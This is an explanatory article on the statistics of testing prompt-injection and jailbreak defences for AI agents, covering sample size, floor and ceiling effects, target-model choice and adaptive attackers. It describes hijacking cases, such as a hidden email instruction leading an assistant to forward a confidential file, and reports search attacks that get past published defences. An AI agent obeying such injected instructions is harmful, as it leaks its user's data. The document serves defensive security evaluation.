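# How model strength, sample size and test design determine whether a security test detects what a defence does

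## What a test of a defence measures

Companies increasingly connect large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to email accounts, code repositories and web browsers. An agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out tasks. Because an agent reads text that strangers wrote, an attacker can try to steer it through that text. Developers defend against this with filters on incoming messages, warnings in the model's instructions, extra training, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. To test a defence, a tester attacks the system with and without it and compares how often the attacks succeed. The result depends heavily on which model the tester attacks, how skilled the attacker is and how many times the tester runs the attack.

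Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model processes, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in outside data such as an email, a file or a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term agent hijacking. Jailbreaking tries to get a model to comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, who rewords the request, adds text to it or changes the model's settings.

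### The parts of a test

For example, an office assistant agent can read its user's email and send messages and attachments. An attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to forward a confidential file to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the attacker's email along with the rest and either forwards the file or does not. The developer then adds a filter that scans incoming mail and withholds messages that look like instructions to the assistant.

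The target model is the model under attack, together with its settings, which include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the degree of randomness in its output. These settings can greatly affect a test's result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated jailbreaking attack against one small open model under several setups that a careful researcher might have chosen. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. If such a setting changes between the run with the filter and the run without it, the measured difference will reflect both the setting and the filter.

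The attacker is whatever produces the attacks, which may be a fixed list of prompts, a search program, another model or a person. The judge decides whether a trial counts as a success. For the office assistant, a short program can check whether the file went to the attacker's address. In jailbreaking tests, another language model often grades the answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that either kind of judge only approximates the definition of success the tester cares about.

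The definition of a successful attack can change the measured success rate by a factor of two. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and roughly half of those also stayed hidden, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%.

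A condition is one combination of target model, attacker and defence setting, run a stated number of times. The simplest test compares an undefended and a defended condition that differ only in the filter, and the judge must apply the same rule in both. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment and found that it had not applied the same rule to all runs. Their grading program could record an attack success only in runs labelled "poisoned", so identical behaviour in a clean run counted as harmless. When they regraded the runs without the labels, 58 supposed successes or hijack attempts were found to be ordinary, authorised work.

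A condition with no attack is easy to add to a test. *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of prompt injection tests on long inputs, includes one. In a paper-reviewing task, a model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time even without an injection.

### Three ways to count success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its goal, and the rate depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose the tester writes five hostile emails, each a test case, and sends each to the assistant four times.

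| Test case | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | success | success | failure | success |
| Email B | failure | failure | success | failure |
| Email C | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Email D | failure | success | failure | failure |
| Email E | failure | failure | failure | failure |

The success rate per attempt is 5 in 20, or 25%. The rate per test case is 3 in 5, or 60%, if an email counts as successful when any of its attempts worked. The rate within k attempts is the share of goals the attacker achieves when allowed k tries at each. With k = 2, emails A and D succeed, so the rate is 40%. The per-test-case rate depends on how many attempts the tester makes. It would have been 20% if the tester had stopped after one attempt per email.

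Published results differ by far more than this. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but over about 12,000 attempts participants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Even the success rate per attempt depends on which attempts are counted, because participants could try an attack and see the response before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divide the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 tries, which gives 3.2% across the models. Dividing by the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging would give 12.8%.

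Comparing success rates measured in different units can show an effect where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the older method sampled one. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

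The unit also changes how large an improvement looks. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5. The rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2% at one attempt and from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts. The gain is 0.3 percentage points per attempt and 3.5 per campaign of 15, although the relative reductions are close (60% and 64%).

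### One filter, three target models

Suppose the office assistant's filter stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the developer is considering three target models. Their baseline rates, meaning their attack success rates per attempt without the filter, are 40%, 10% and 1%. The filter lowers these to 20%, 5% and 0.5%. The defence effect, meaning the change the filter causes, is therefore 20, 5 and 0.5 percentage points respectively. Expressed as a ratio, the effect is one half for all three models.

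These numbers are invented but plausible. Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. CAISI measured an average of 57% across five hijacking tasks against an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some of the attacks were written for that model. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that content filtering alone reduced attack success from 73.2% to 41.0%, a relative reduction of 44%.

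### Why repeated runs differ

A language model normally draws each piece of its output at random from the likely candidates, so the same hostile email can succeed in one run and fail in the next with nothing changed. In an agent the differences grow because each action shapes the next. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a cascade in which a small early divergence leads to a quite different outcome. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents and not attacks, ran one agent configuration five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, so a steady total can hide a lot of variation in individual cases.

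The choice of test cases adds a separate source of variation, because another hundred hostile emails would include easier and harder ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of a measured rate accordingly:

variance of the rate = (variance between test cases + average variance within a test case) / n

where n is the number of test cases. Sending each email several times shrinks the within-case part only. To reduce the other part the tester needs more emails.

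A tester can also switch the randomness off, so that the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text, but then repeating a request adds no information. The log that Ahmed and Abbas audited held 10,200 runs with randomness off, but only 180 distinct requests, each repeated at least 11 times with identical results. Beyer and colleagues also object to this setting because people rarely use chatbots that way, and a model that looks robust under it may still give harmful answers fairly often in ordinary use.

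### How precise a measured rate is

The standard error expresses how far a measured rate typically lands from the true one. For a rate p, written as a fraction, over n independent trials, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose the tester writes 100 different hostile emails and sends each once to the 40% model without the filter, and 40 succeed. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 30.4% to 49.6%. If the tester repeated the test many times with new emails, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

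With the filter on, 20 emails succeed, with a standard error of 4.0 points. The standard error of the difference between the conditions combines the two:

SE of the difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² ) = √( 0.049² + 0.040² ) = 0.063

The measured effect is 20 points, with an interval of 7.6 to 32.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so the tester has good evidence that the filter lowers the rate on this model, but only a rough estimate of how much.

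The table gives the same calculation for each model, assuming that the counts come out exactly as the true rates predict.

| Target model | Successes in 100, no filter | Successes in 100, filter | Measured effect | 95% interval of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% model | 40 | 20 | 20 points | 7.6 to 32.4 points |
| 10% model | 10 | 5 | 5 points | −2.3 to 12.3 points |
| 1% model | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 point | too few successes for this formula |

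A hundred trials is a normal size for a test in this field. Beyer and colleagues report that common jailbreaking data sets contain 100 to 500 prompts. They calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the success rate.

The formulas assume independent trials. Ten emails sent ten times each do not make a hundred independent trials, and Miller found on one reading test, where groups of questions shared a passage, that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. There is some relief in the other direction when both conditions use the same emails. An email that fools the assistant without the filter is also more likely than most to fool it with the filter, and the tester can subtract this shared part:

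SE of the paired difference = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. With r = 0.5, the interval for the 40% model narrows to between 11 and 29 points. For the 10% model it becomes −0.3 to 10.3 points, which still includes zero.

### When a test detects no effect

We assume in this example that the filter halves the success rate on the 10% model, so a tester who saw the interval of −2.3 to 12.3 points and reported that the filter does nothing would be wrong. The result shows only that a test with 100 emails per condition did not detect an effect. The test had too little statistical power, meaning too small a chance of detecting an effect of this size.

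Real experiments have the same problem. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of a small open model with and without a warning in its prompt, with 24 samples per condition. For the most effective type of attack, about 50% of attempts succeeded without the warning and 46% with it. If those rates stand for 12 and 11 successes, the formula above gives an effect of 4 points with an interval from −24 to 32. The data are therefore consistent with a useless warning, but also with one that cut the rate from 50% to 25%, as good as the office assistant's filter, or one that made attacks considerably more successful. The true interval is probably even wider, because the experiment sampled each prompt twice.

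The same caution applies to comparisons across models. Dziemian and colleagues found a statistically insignificant correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a science exam and the success rate of attacks against them. With only 13 models, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at about −0.74 to 0.29, which is compatible with either a strong tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better or no tendency at all.

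A test can give evidence that a defence does very little, but only if the interval is narrow and the smallest worthwhile effect was set beforehand. Suppose the tester sends 10,000 emails per condition to a model with a baseline rate near 40% and finds a difference of 0.2 points. The interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.6 points. If the developer had already decided that a filter must gain at least 5 points to be worth using, the test shows that this one is not worth using for that model and those attacks.

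### Does the defence help, and how bad are the failures that remain?

A tester may want to know whether a defence lowers the attack success rate, or how often and how badly the defended system will still fail in use. A defence can lower the rate and still leave a system that attackers usually break if they have enough attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a graphical interface, the attack success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

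To learn whether the defence helps, the tester needs to run the same attacks with and without it, against a model that they beat often enough for a reduction to show. The 40% model works well, and the best model for this test may be one too vulnerable to deploy. With the 1% model, the filter has almost nothing to reduce (a floor effect). A model on which nearly every attack succeeds in both conditions can also hide a real reduction (a ceiling effect).

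To learn about the remaining failures, the tester has to attack the system as people will use it, with its defences on, using the strongest attacker available and many attempts. Testing without the defences adds little here. Averages are also less useful for this purpose, and *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* recommends reporting the worst case and the frequency of security-critical failures alongside the mean. A test that finds no failures should also report an upper bound on the failure rate. By the calculation in *Membrane* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, a guard that lets through none of 320 harmful prompts may still have a true failure rate of up to 1.2%. With its filter on, the 1% model forwards the file for one hostile email in 200. That means about five leaked files over 1,000 such emails, but a test with 100 emails would record no successful attacks about 60%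 of the time.

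## Choosing the target models

The office assistant's filter halves the attack success rate on all three models, which is a drop of 20 percentage points on the 40% model but only half a point on the 1% model. The filter is therefore less effective on strong models (those that resist attacks well) when the developer measures the drop in percentage points, but equally effective on all three when the developer measures it as a proportion of the original rate.

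### Points, ratios and odds

If p₀ is the baseline attack success rate and p₁ is the rate with the defence, the effect in points is p₀ − p₁ and the effect as a ratio is p₁ / p₀. A third scale uses odds, p / (1 − p), the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. The odds ratio is the odds with the defence divided by the odds without it, and its natural logarithm is the change in log-odds.

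| Target model | Rate without and with the filter | Points | Ratio | Odds ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% model | 40% and 20% | 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.98 |
| 10% model | 10% and 5% | 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.75 |
| 1% model | 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

The filter's effect is 40 times as large for the weakest model as for the strongest when measured in percentage points, but only somewhat larger when measured in log-odds.

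The choice of scale can even reverse which model appears to benefit more from a defence. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 80% on a weak model and from 10% to 5% on a strong one. The weak model has the larger reduction in percentage points (10 against 5), but the strong model has the larger relative reduction (50% against 11%). The odds ratios are 0.44 for the weak model and 0.47 for the strong one, so the defence works about equally well on both by that measure.

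Each scale suits a different purpose. Points give the number of successful attacks a defence prevents per hundred attempts, which a developer needs when weighing the defence against its drawbacks. A ratio suits a filter that catches a fixed share of hostile messages before they reach the model. Log-odds suit a defence that makes the model generally less likely to comply, such as a warning in its instructions, but this is a modelling assumption the tester should check.

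The type of defence also affects where a ceiling appears. If a filter deletes half of all hostile emails, the success rate halves even on a model that obeys every email it reads, so a single-attempt test would show an effect of 50 points. By contrast, a warning that multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 0.375 would have its largest effect on a model with a 62% success rate, lowering it to 38%. It would lower a 99% rate only to 97.4%.

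### How the attempt budget moves a result

An attacker who may try repeatedly can turn a floor effect into a visible difference, or a visible difference into a ceiling effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to the office assistant.

| Attempts allowed | 40% model, without and with filter | 10% model | 1% model |
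|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% and 20% | 10% and 5% | 1% and 0.5% |
| 5 | 92% and 67% | 41% and 23% | 4.9% and 2.5% |
| 20 | nearly 100% and 98.8% | 88% and 64% | 18% and 10% |
| 100 | 100% and 100% | nearly 100% and 99.4% | 63% and 39% |

With 20 attempts, the filter seems useless on the 40% model, although it still halves the success rate of each attempt. On the 1% model, the filter lowers the chance of at least one successful attack by half a point at one attempt and by 24 points at 100. For a filter that halves the per-attempt rate, this reduction is largest when the number of attempts is roughly 1.4 divided by the baseline rate, which is about 3 attempts for the 40% model, 13 for the 10% model and 140 for the 1% model.

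Measuring the larger gap takes more attempts. A hundred campaigns of 100 attempts each use 10,000 attempts per condition, and comparing the per-attempt success rates over those 10,000 attempts would detect the filter's effect at least as reliably. The number of attempts per campaign matters mainly because published tests often report only the success rate within k attempts, and readers then have to work out whether a small difference means that the defence is weak or that k is too large for the model.

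Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report published with the model) has a clear example of a ceiling. Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, attacked coding agents in 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each. Against the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, 45.26% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 8.70% with them, a reduction of four fifths. But Shade broke all 40 scenarios in both conditions, so counting only broken scenarios would have shown no effect. These figures are for Sonnet 4.6 with "thinking" switched off, so it did not write out its reasoning before acting. Shade had also trained on Sonnet 4.6, which raised its success rate.

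On a much stronger model, the same budget made the effect easier to see. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, scanning incoming data lowered the attack success rate per attempt from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40. Independent attempts at 0.56% would have broken about 27 scenarios rather than 13, so the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, and the formula above is only a first approximation.

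### Anthropic's browser test of late 2025

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets a model read web pages and act on them. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it published a test of the extension with four target models. It tested each model without safeguards, with the safeguards from the extension's first preview, and with an improved set. The safeguards included classifiers, which scan untrusted content for injected instructions, and an intervention that steers the model after a classifier flags something. The attacker was a program that tried and combined known injection techniques. It made 100 attempts in each web environment.

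Anthropic reports only a range for its sample sizes, about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per bar of its chart. The intervals below therefore assume 2,700 independent attempts in every condition.

| Target model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Effect of old safeguards (95% interval) | Improved safeguards | Relative reduction, old and improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 3.1 points (1.4 to 4.8) | 2.0% | 22% and 86% |
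| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 3.0 points (1.2 to 4.8) | 1.9% | 22% and 86% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 0.9 points (−0.8 to 2.6) | 2.4% | 8% and 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 0.4 points (−1.0 to 1.8) | 1.4% | 5% and 83% |

A tester who had only Sonnet 4 would conclude that the old safeguards helped a little. With only Opus 4.5, the same tester would have found no detectable effect. It is tempting to infer from this that the safeguards worked on Sonnet 4 and failed on Opus 4.5, but one interval can exclude zero and another include it even when the true effects are equal. The tester has to compare the effects directly. They differ by 3.1 − 0.4 = 2.7 points, and since the standard errors of the two effects are 0.89 and 0.73 points,

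SE of the difference between effects = √( 0.89² + 0.73² ) = 1.15 points

which gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 5.0 points. With 2,200 attempts per condition the interval would be 0.2 to 5.2, so the result holds across the sample sizes that Anthropic reports, though only just.

The same comparison is inconclusive on the ratio scale. The old safeguards left 78% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 4 still working, and 95% of those on Opus 4.5. The ratio of these figures is 0.82, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value for equal relative effects. The interval on the log-odds scale also includes no difference. The data therefore support the claim that the old safeguards took more percentage points off the attack success rate for Sonnet 4, but they do not establish that the safeguards stopped a larger share of the attacks on it.

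Even the result in points depends on attempts being independent, which is doubtful. At 100 attempts per environment, 2,700 attempts come from about 27 environments, or somewhat more if the models never encountered some of the attacks. If attempts within an environment are similar enough to double the variance, the interval for the difference between the effects widens to between −0.5 and 5.9 points. The interval for the old safeguards' effect on Sonnet 4 alone would still exclude zero, at 0.6 to 5.6 points. Using the same environments in every condition would narrow the intervals, but the published figures do not show by how much.

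The safeguards removed only 0.9 points from Haiku 4.5's baseline, whereas a 22% reduction would have removed about 2.7. Greater resistance to attacks does not readily explain the small effect, because Haiku's baseline was close to those of the two Sonnet models. The safeguards work partly by steering the model after a classifier raises a flag, and Haiku may respond differently to that steering. Chance could also explain the result, because the interval for the difference between the effects on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 is −0.2 to 4.6 points, which includes zero.

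The choice of target mattered much less for the improved safeguards. They cut the success rate by 80% to 86% on every model, and the effect on Opus 4.5 was 6.6 points (interval 5.5 to 7.7). A strong defence can be detected even on a fairly resistant model, so a floor is mainly a problem when testing moderately effective defences.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the browser test with harder ones. For the version in the Claude Opus 4.8 card, published in May 2026, professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed new attacks for 129 web environments. Each model faced ten attempts per environment. The later cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also report results on 129 environments, with newer safeguards, and repeat the undefended rate for Opus 4.8 unchanged. All rates in the table are per attempt, with thinking on.

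| Target model | Without safeguards | Safeguards of May 2026 | Newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% | 1.16% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% | not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | not reported | 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% | not reported |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | not reported | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | not reported | 0% |

The safeguards of May 2026 reduced the attack success rate by 53% on Sonnet 4.6, 90% on Opus 4.7, 98% on Opus 4.8 and 59% on Mythos Preview. The relative reduction was smallest on the weakest and strongest models, so it did not consistently rise or fall with model strength. However, the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models, which Anthropic notes may miss weaknesses specific to those models.

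The most vulnerable target is the most useful one for comparing two sets of safeguards. On Sonnet 4.6, attack success was 22 points lower with the newer set than with the older one. On Mythos Preview, even a perfect set could have improved on the older one by only 2.4 points. When few attacks succeed without safeguards, a test can reliably detect only a large proportional reduction. Undefended, Sonnet 5 had an attack success rate of 0.93%, or about 12 successes in 1,290 attempts, and the newer safeguards stopped all of them. A defence that stopped half would have left about 6, which a test of this size cannot reliably distinguish from 12.

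When attacks rarely succeed, safeguards can appear to make matters worse. In Anthropic's computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, attacks on Opus 5 without thinking succeeded in 0.39% of attempts without safeguards and 0.43% with them. Anthropic attributes the rise to one additional success in 2,800 attempts. The test has only 14 scenarios, so each newly broken scenario adds 7.1 percentage points to the share of scenarios broken. For Opus 4.8 with thinking, safeguards raised that share from 50.0% to 57.1% because, as Anthropic explains, one scenario went from 0 successes in 200 attempts to 1. Over the same attempts, the model's per-attempt success rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%.

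A model may also be at the floor in one setting and well above it in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed without safeguards, so no defence could have shown a benefit there. In computer use, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Nearly all of these pairs of defended and undefended rates come from one developer, Anthropic. When VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in spring 2026, it found that OpenAI gave a single robustness score for known attacks and Google gave no figure for prompt injection. Meta had tested its separate guardrails on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, where they lowered the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. It is therefore largely unknown how far the patterns in Claude models hold for other model families.

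### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the best possible result that it no longer distinguishes between them. On a security benchmark, this is a floor effect across a whole group of models. Anthropic has stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It now uses a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were selected because they worked across several models. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts on this benchmark ranges from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 43.9% for GPT 5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so some of these rates may not reflect the model alone.

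Anthropic's browser test followed the same pattern. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in an earlier version of the test, attacks succeeded in 1 of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them. That version could therefore show almost nothing about the safeguards' effect on this model. On the new set of 129 environments, attackers broke the same model in 14.0% of environments without safeguards and 6.2% with them, a difference of about 8 points, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 15 if one treats the environments as independent. The harder attacks and environments raised the success rate above the floor. A tester who has to use a particular target can therefore still avoid a floor effect by changing the attacker.

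### The same attack and defence on different targets

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform on which an attacking program and a defending program compete over a shared target. The target is a chatbot whose document store contains invented secrets, such as account numbers and override codes, so the judge can check whether a leak is real. One attacker faced four defences, made by running each of two designs with a large and a small model. The designs were a three-stage classifier and a deliberately minimal filter that consists of a single yes-or-no question to a model. Each pairing of a defence with a target ran for 30 rounds.

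When the minimal filter ran on its small model, the attacker succeeded in none of 30 rounds against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 21 of 30 against Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Against Gemini, the attacker's success rate was between 0.000 and 0.033 for all four defences, so a tester who had used only that target could not have ranked them. Against Ministral, the success rate was 0.700 with the minimal filter on its small model, 0.633 with the filter on its other model, and 0.000 with the three-stage classifier on either model.

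The platform also records what ended each round, which shows how a resistant target can make a useless defence look effective. In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal defence had a perfect defence rate although it blocked nothing, because the target refused every attack. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds that the defence blocked or filtered and was zero in this run.

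The experiment is small, and most pairings ran only once. When the researchers ran the minimal filter three times against another target, GPT-4o, the attacker's success rate was 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. The platform did not record which model served each target, so the researchers worked it out later from request logs, and they are less certain of the match for Gemini. Even so, a gap of 21 successes to none is far too large to be explained by ordinary variation between runs.

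Their claim that no platform setting can substitute for a weaker model has less support. When they told GPT-4o to be as permissive as possible, they measured a success rate of 0.100, against an average of 0.133 without that instruction. There were too few successes to rule out that the instruction raised or lowered the true rate considerably. The result does show that GPT-4o remained a much harder target than Ministral even with the instruction.

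### Choosing by measured resistance

A small, old or less capable model is not necessarily a weak target. In the 2026 prompt injection competition, where attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its capability did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a hard science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The 2026 system cards also show that, without safeguards in the browser, the smaller Sonnet 5 resisted attacks far better than Mythos 5.

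Resistance also depends on the setting. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tasks with text-based tools. Switching off a model's thinking has no consistent effect. In Anthropic's coding test, switching it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 without defences from 7.03% to 17.44%, while in the browser test it lowered the rate from 31.5% to 17.8%. The tester should therefore measure each candidate's baseline rate using the same setting and attacks as the real test.

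### The case for a weaker target and the objection to it

Testing a defence on a weaker target shows whether its mechanism works at all, because attacks succeed often enough without the defence to leave room for a reduction. Measuring the contribution of a moderate defence requires such a permissive target. Shen and colleagues argue that this is true of any defence, but the effect of the improved browser safeguards of 2025 was clear even on Opus 4.5.

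A result from a weak model may not carry over to the model people will use, because the attacks that beat a weak model are often different from those that beat a strong one. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

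Suppose that 40% of attacks on the office assistant succeed when it runs on a weak model and 1% succeed when it runs on a strong one. Nine tenths of the successful attacks on the weak model are crude, and a new filter catches every crude attack but no subtle ones. The filter lowers the weak model's rate from 40% to 4%. If crude attacks already fail against the strong model, its rate stays at 1%. An accurate test on the weak model would therefore mislead a developer who planned to deploy the strong one.

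The 2026 browser figures show that a result from one model can also underestimate how well a defence works on another. The May safeguards cut the attack success rate on Sonnet 4.6 to 47% of its undefended level. The same ratio would predict a defended rate of about 15% for Opus 4.8, but Anthropic measured 0.5%. For Mythos Preview it predicts 2.7%, close to the measured 2.4%, so a ratio from one model is at best a rough guide to another.

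Test results are more likely to carry over from one target model to another for some defences than for others. A filter that deletes messages before the model reads them catches the same messages whichever model it protects, although which messages are dangerous depends on the model. The effect of a warning, or of a classifier that steers the model, also depends on how the model reacts, and a weaker model may ignore an instruction that a stronger one follows.

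The asymmetry that Dziemian and colleagues found suggests a partial solution for testing the first kind of defence. The tester can collect attacks that beat the strong model and run them on the weaker one, with and without the filter. These attacks will usually succeed often enough without the filter for its effect to show, and they are the ones that matter for deployment. The method is limited because successful attacks on a strong model are rare (the competition's benchmark had only 44 for Opus 4.5), and several of them may be variations on one idea.

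### A rule for choosing the spread

Three targets are a reasonable minimum. The first is the model that people will use, with its real settings. The second is a model that the chosen attacks succeed against about 30% to 70% of the time without the defence. In that range, a moderate reduction can show whether the defence acts on the ratio or on the odds. The third is a model whose attack success rate without the defence falls between those of the other two.

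An older version of the deployed model is a good candidate for the weak target, because it probably behaves more like the deployed model than another company's model would. The third target should come from a different family if the developer wants to make a claim about models in general. With only two targets, any difference in effect could be due to resistance or to some other difference between the models. If Anthropic had tested only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 in 2025, the old safeguards would have seemed to have less effect on more resistant models, a pattern that the Haiku 4.5 results cast doubt on.

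A pilot of about 50 different attacks on each undefended model is enough to sort the candidates, since the standard error is then at most 7 percentage points. The tester should measure the baseline again in the main test, because a model chosen for its high attack success rate in the pilot will often have a slightly lower rate the second time. The tester must keep the attacker, the judge and the surrounding software the same across targets, and should log the exact version of each target model.

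The tester should report the results for each target separately, in percentage points and as a ratio, with an interval for any difference in effect that the developer wants to claim. Averaging over the three office-assistant models would give an effect of 8.5 points, which is wrong for all three. If the developer plans to deploy the 1% model, the tester should measure the filter's effect on the 40% model and use the runs on the 1% model to find attacks that succeed against that model. The developer can then check whether the filter catches those attacks.

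## Choosing the attacker and the attack

Runs on the 1% model produce successful attacks only if the attacker is skilled enough to find them. A weak attacker can also make a useless filter look good. Suppose the tester copies 100 hostile emails from a public collection, and the developer built the office assistant's filter by studying the same collection. On the 40% model, 40 emails succeed without the filter and none with it, so the filter looks perfect. But an attacker who notices that these emails fail might get past the filter just by rewording them.

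The same emails can make a useful filter look unnecessary. If a newer model already ignores all 100, none will succeed with or without the filter. A more inventive attacker might have succeeded 30% of the time without the filter and 10% with it, and the test would miss that difference.

The copied emails are a static attack set, a list that the tester fixes before testing the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker develops or adjusts the attack against the defence being tested.

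### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers tested eight of the defences with a search program on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks. In each round, a language model wrote new versions of an attack after seeing earlier attempts and the target's responses. A second model scored the results, and the program built on the most promising attacks. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. For comparison, they also ran AgentDojo's standard static attack template.

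The table covers seven of these defences on two target models. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four scan for attacks. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
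|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the static attack. Against the search attack, MELON lowers the attack's success rate by only 11 percentage points and PIGuard by 29. PIGuard also reduces the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completes from 74% to 39%.

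On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeds, so a tester using only that attack would conclude that the model needs no defence. The search breaks the undefended model in 75% of scenarios, and Spotlighting lowers this to 47%. If the 80 scenarios are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 13 to 43 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences which only change the prompt add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini result. However, they ran the search only once per scenario, and its results vary considerably between runs. They also expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini much more often.

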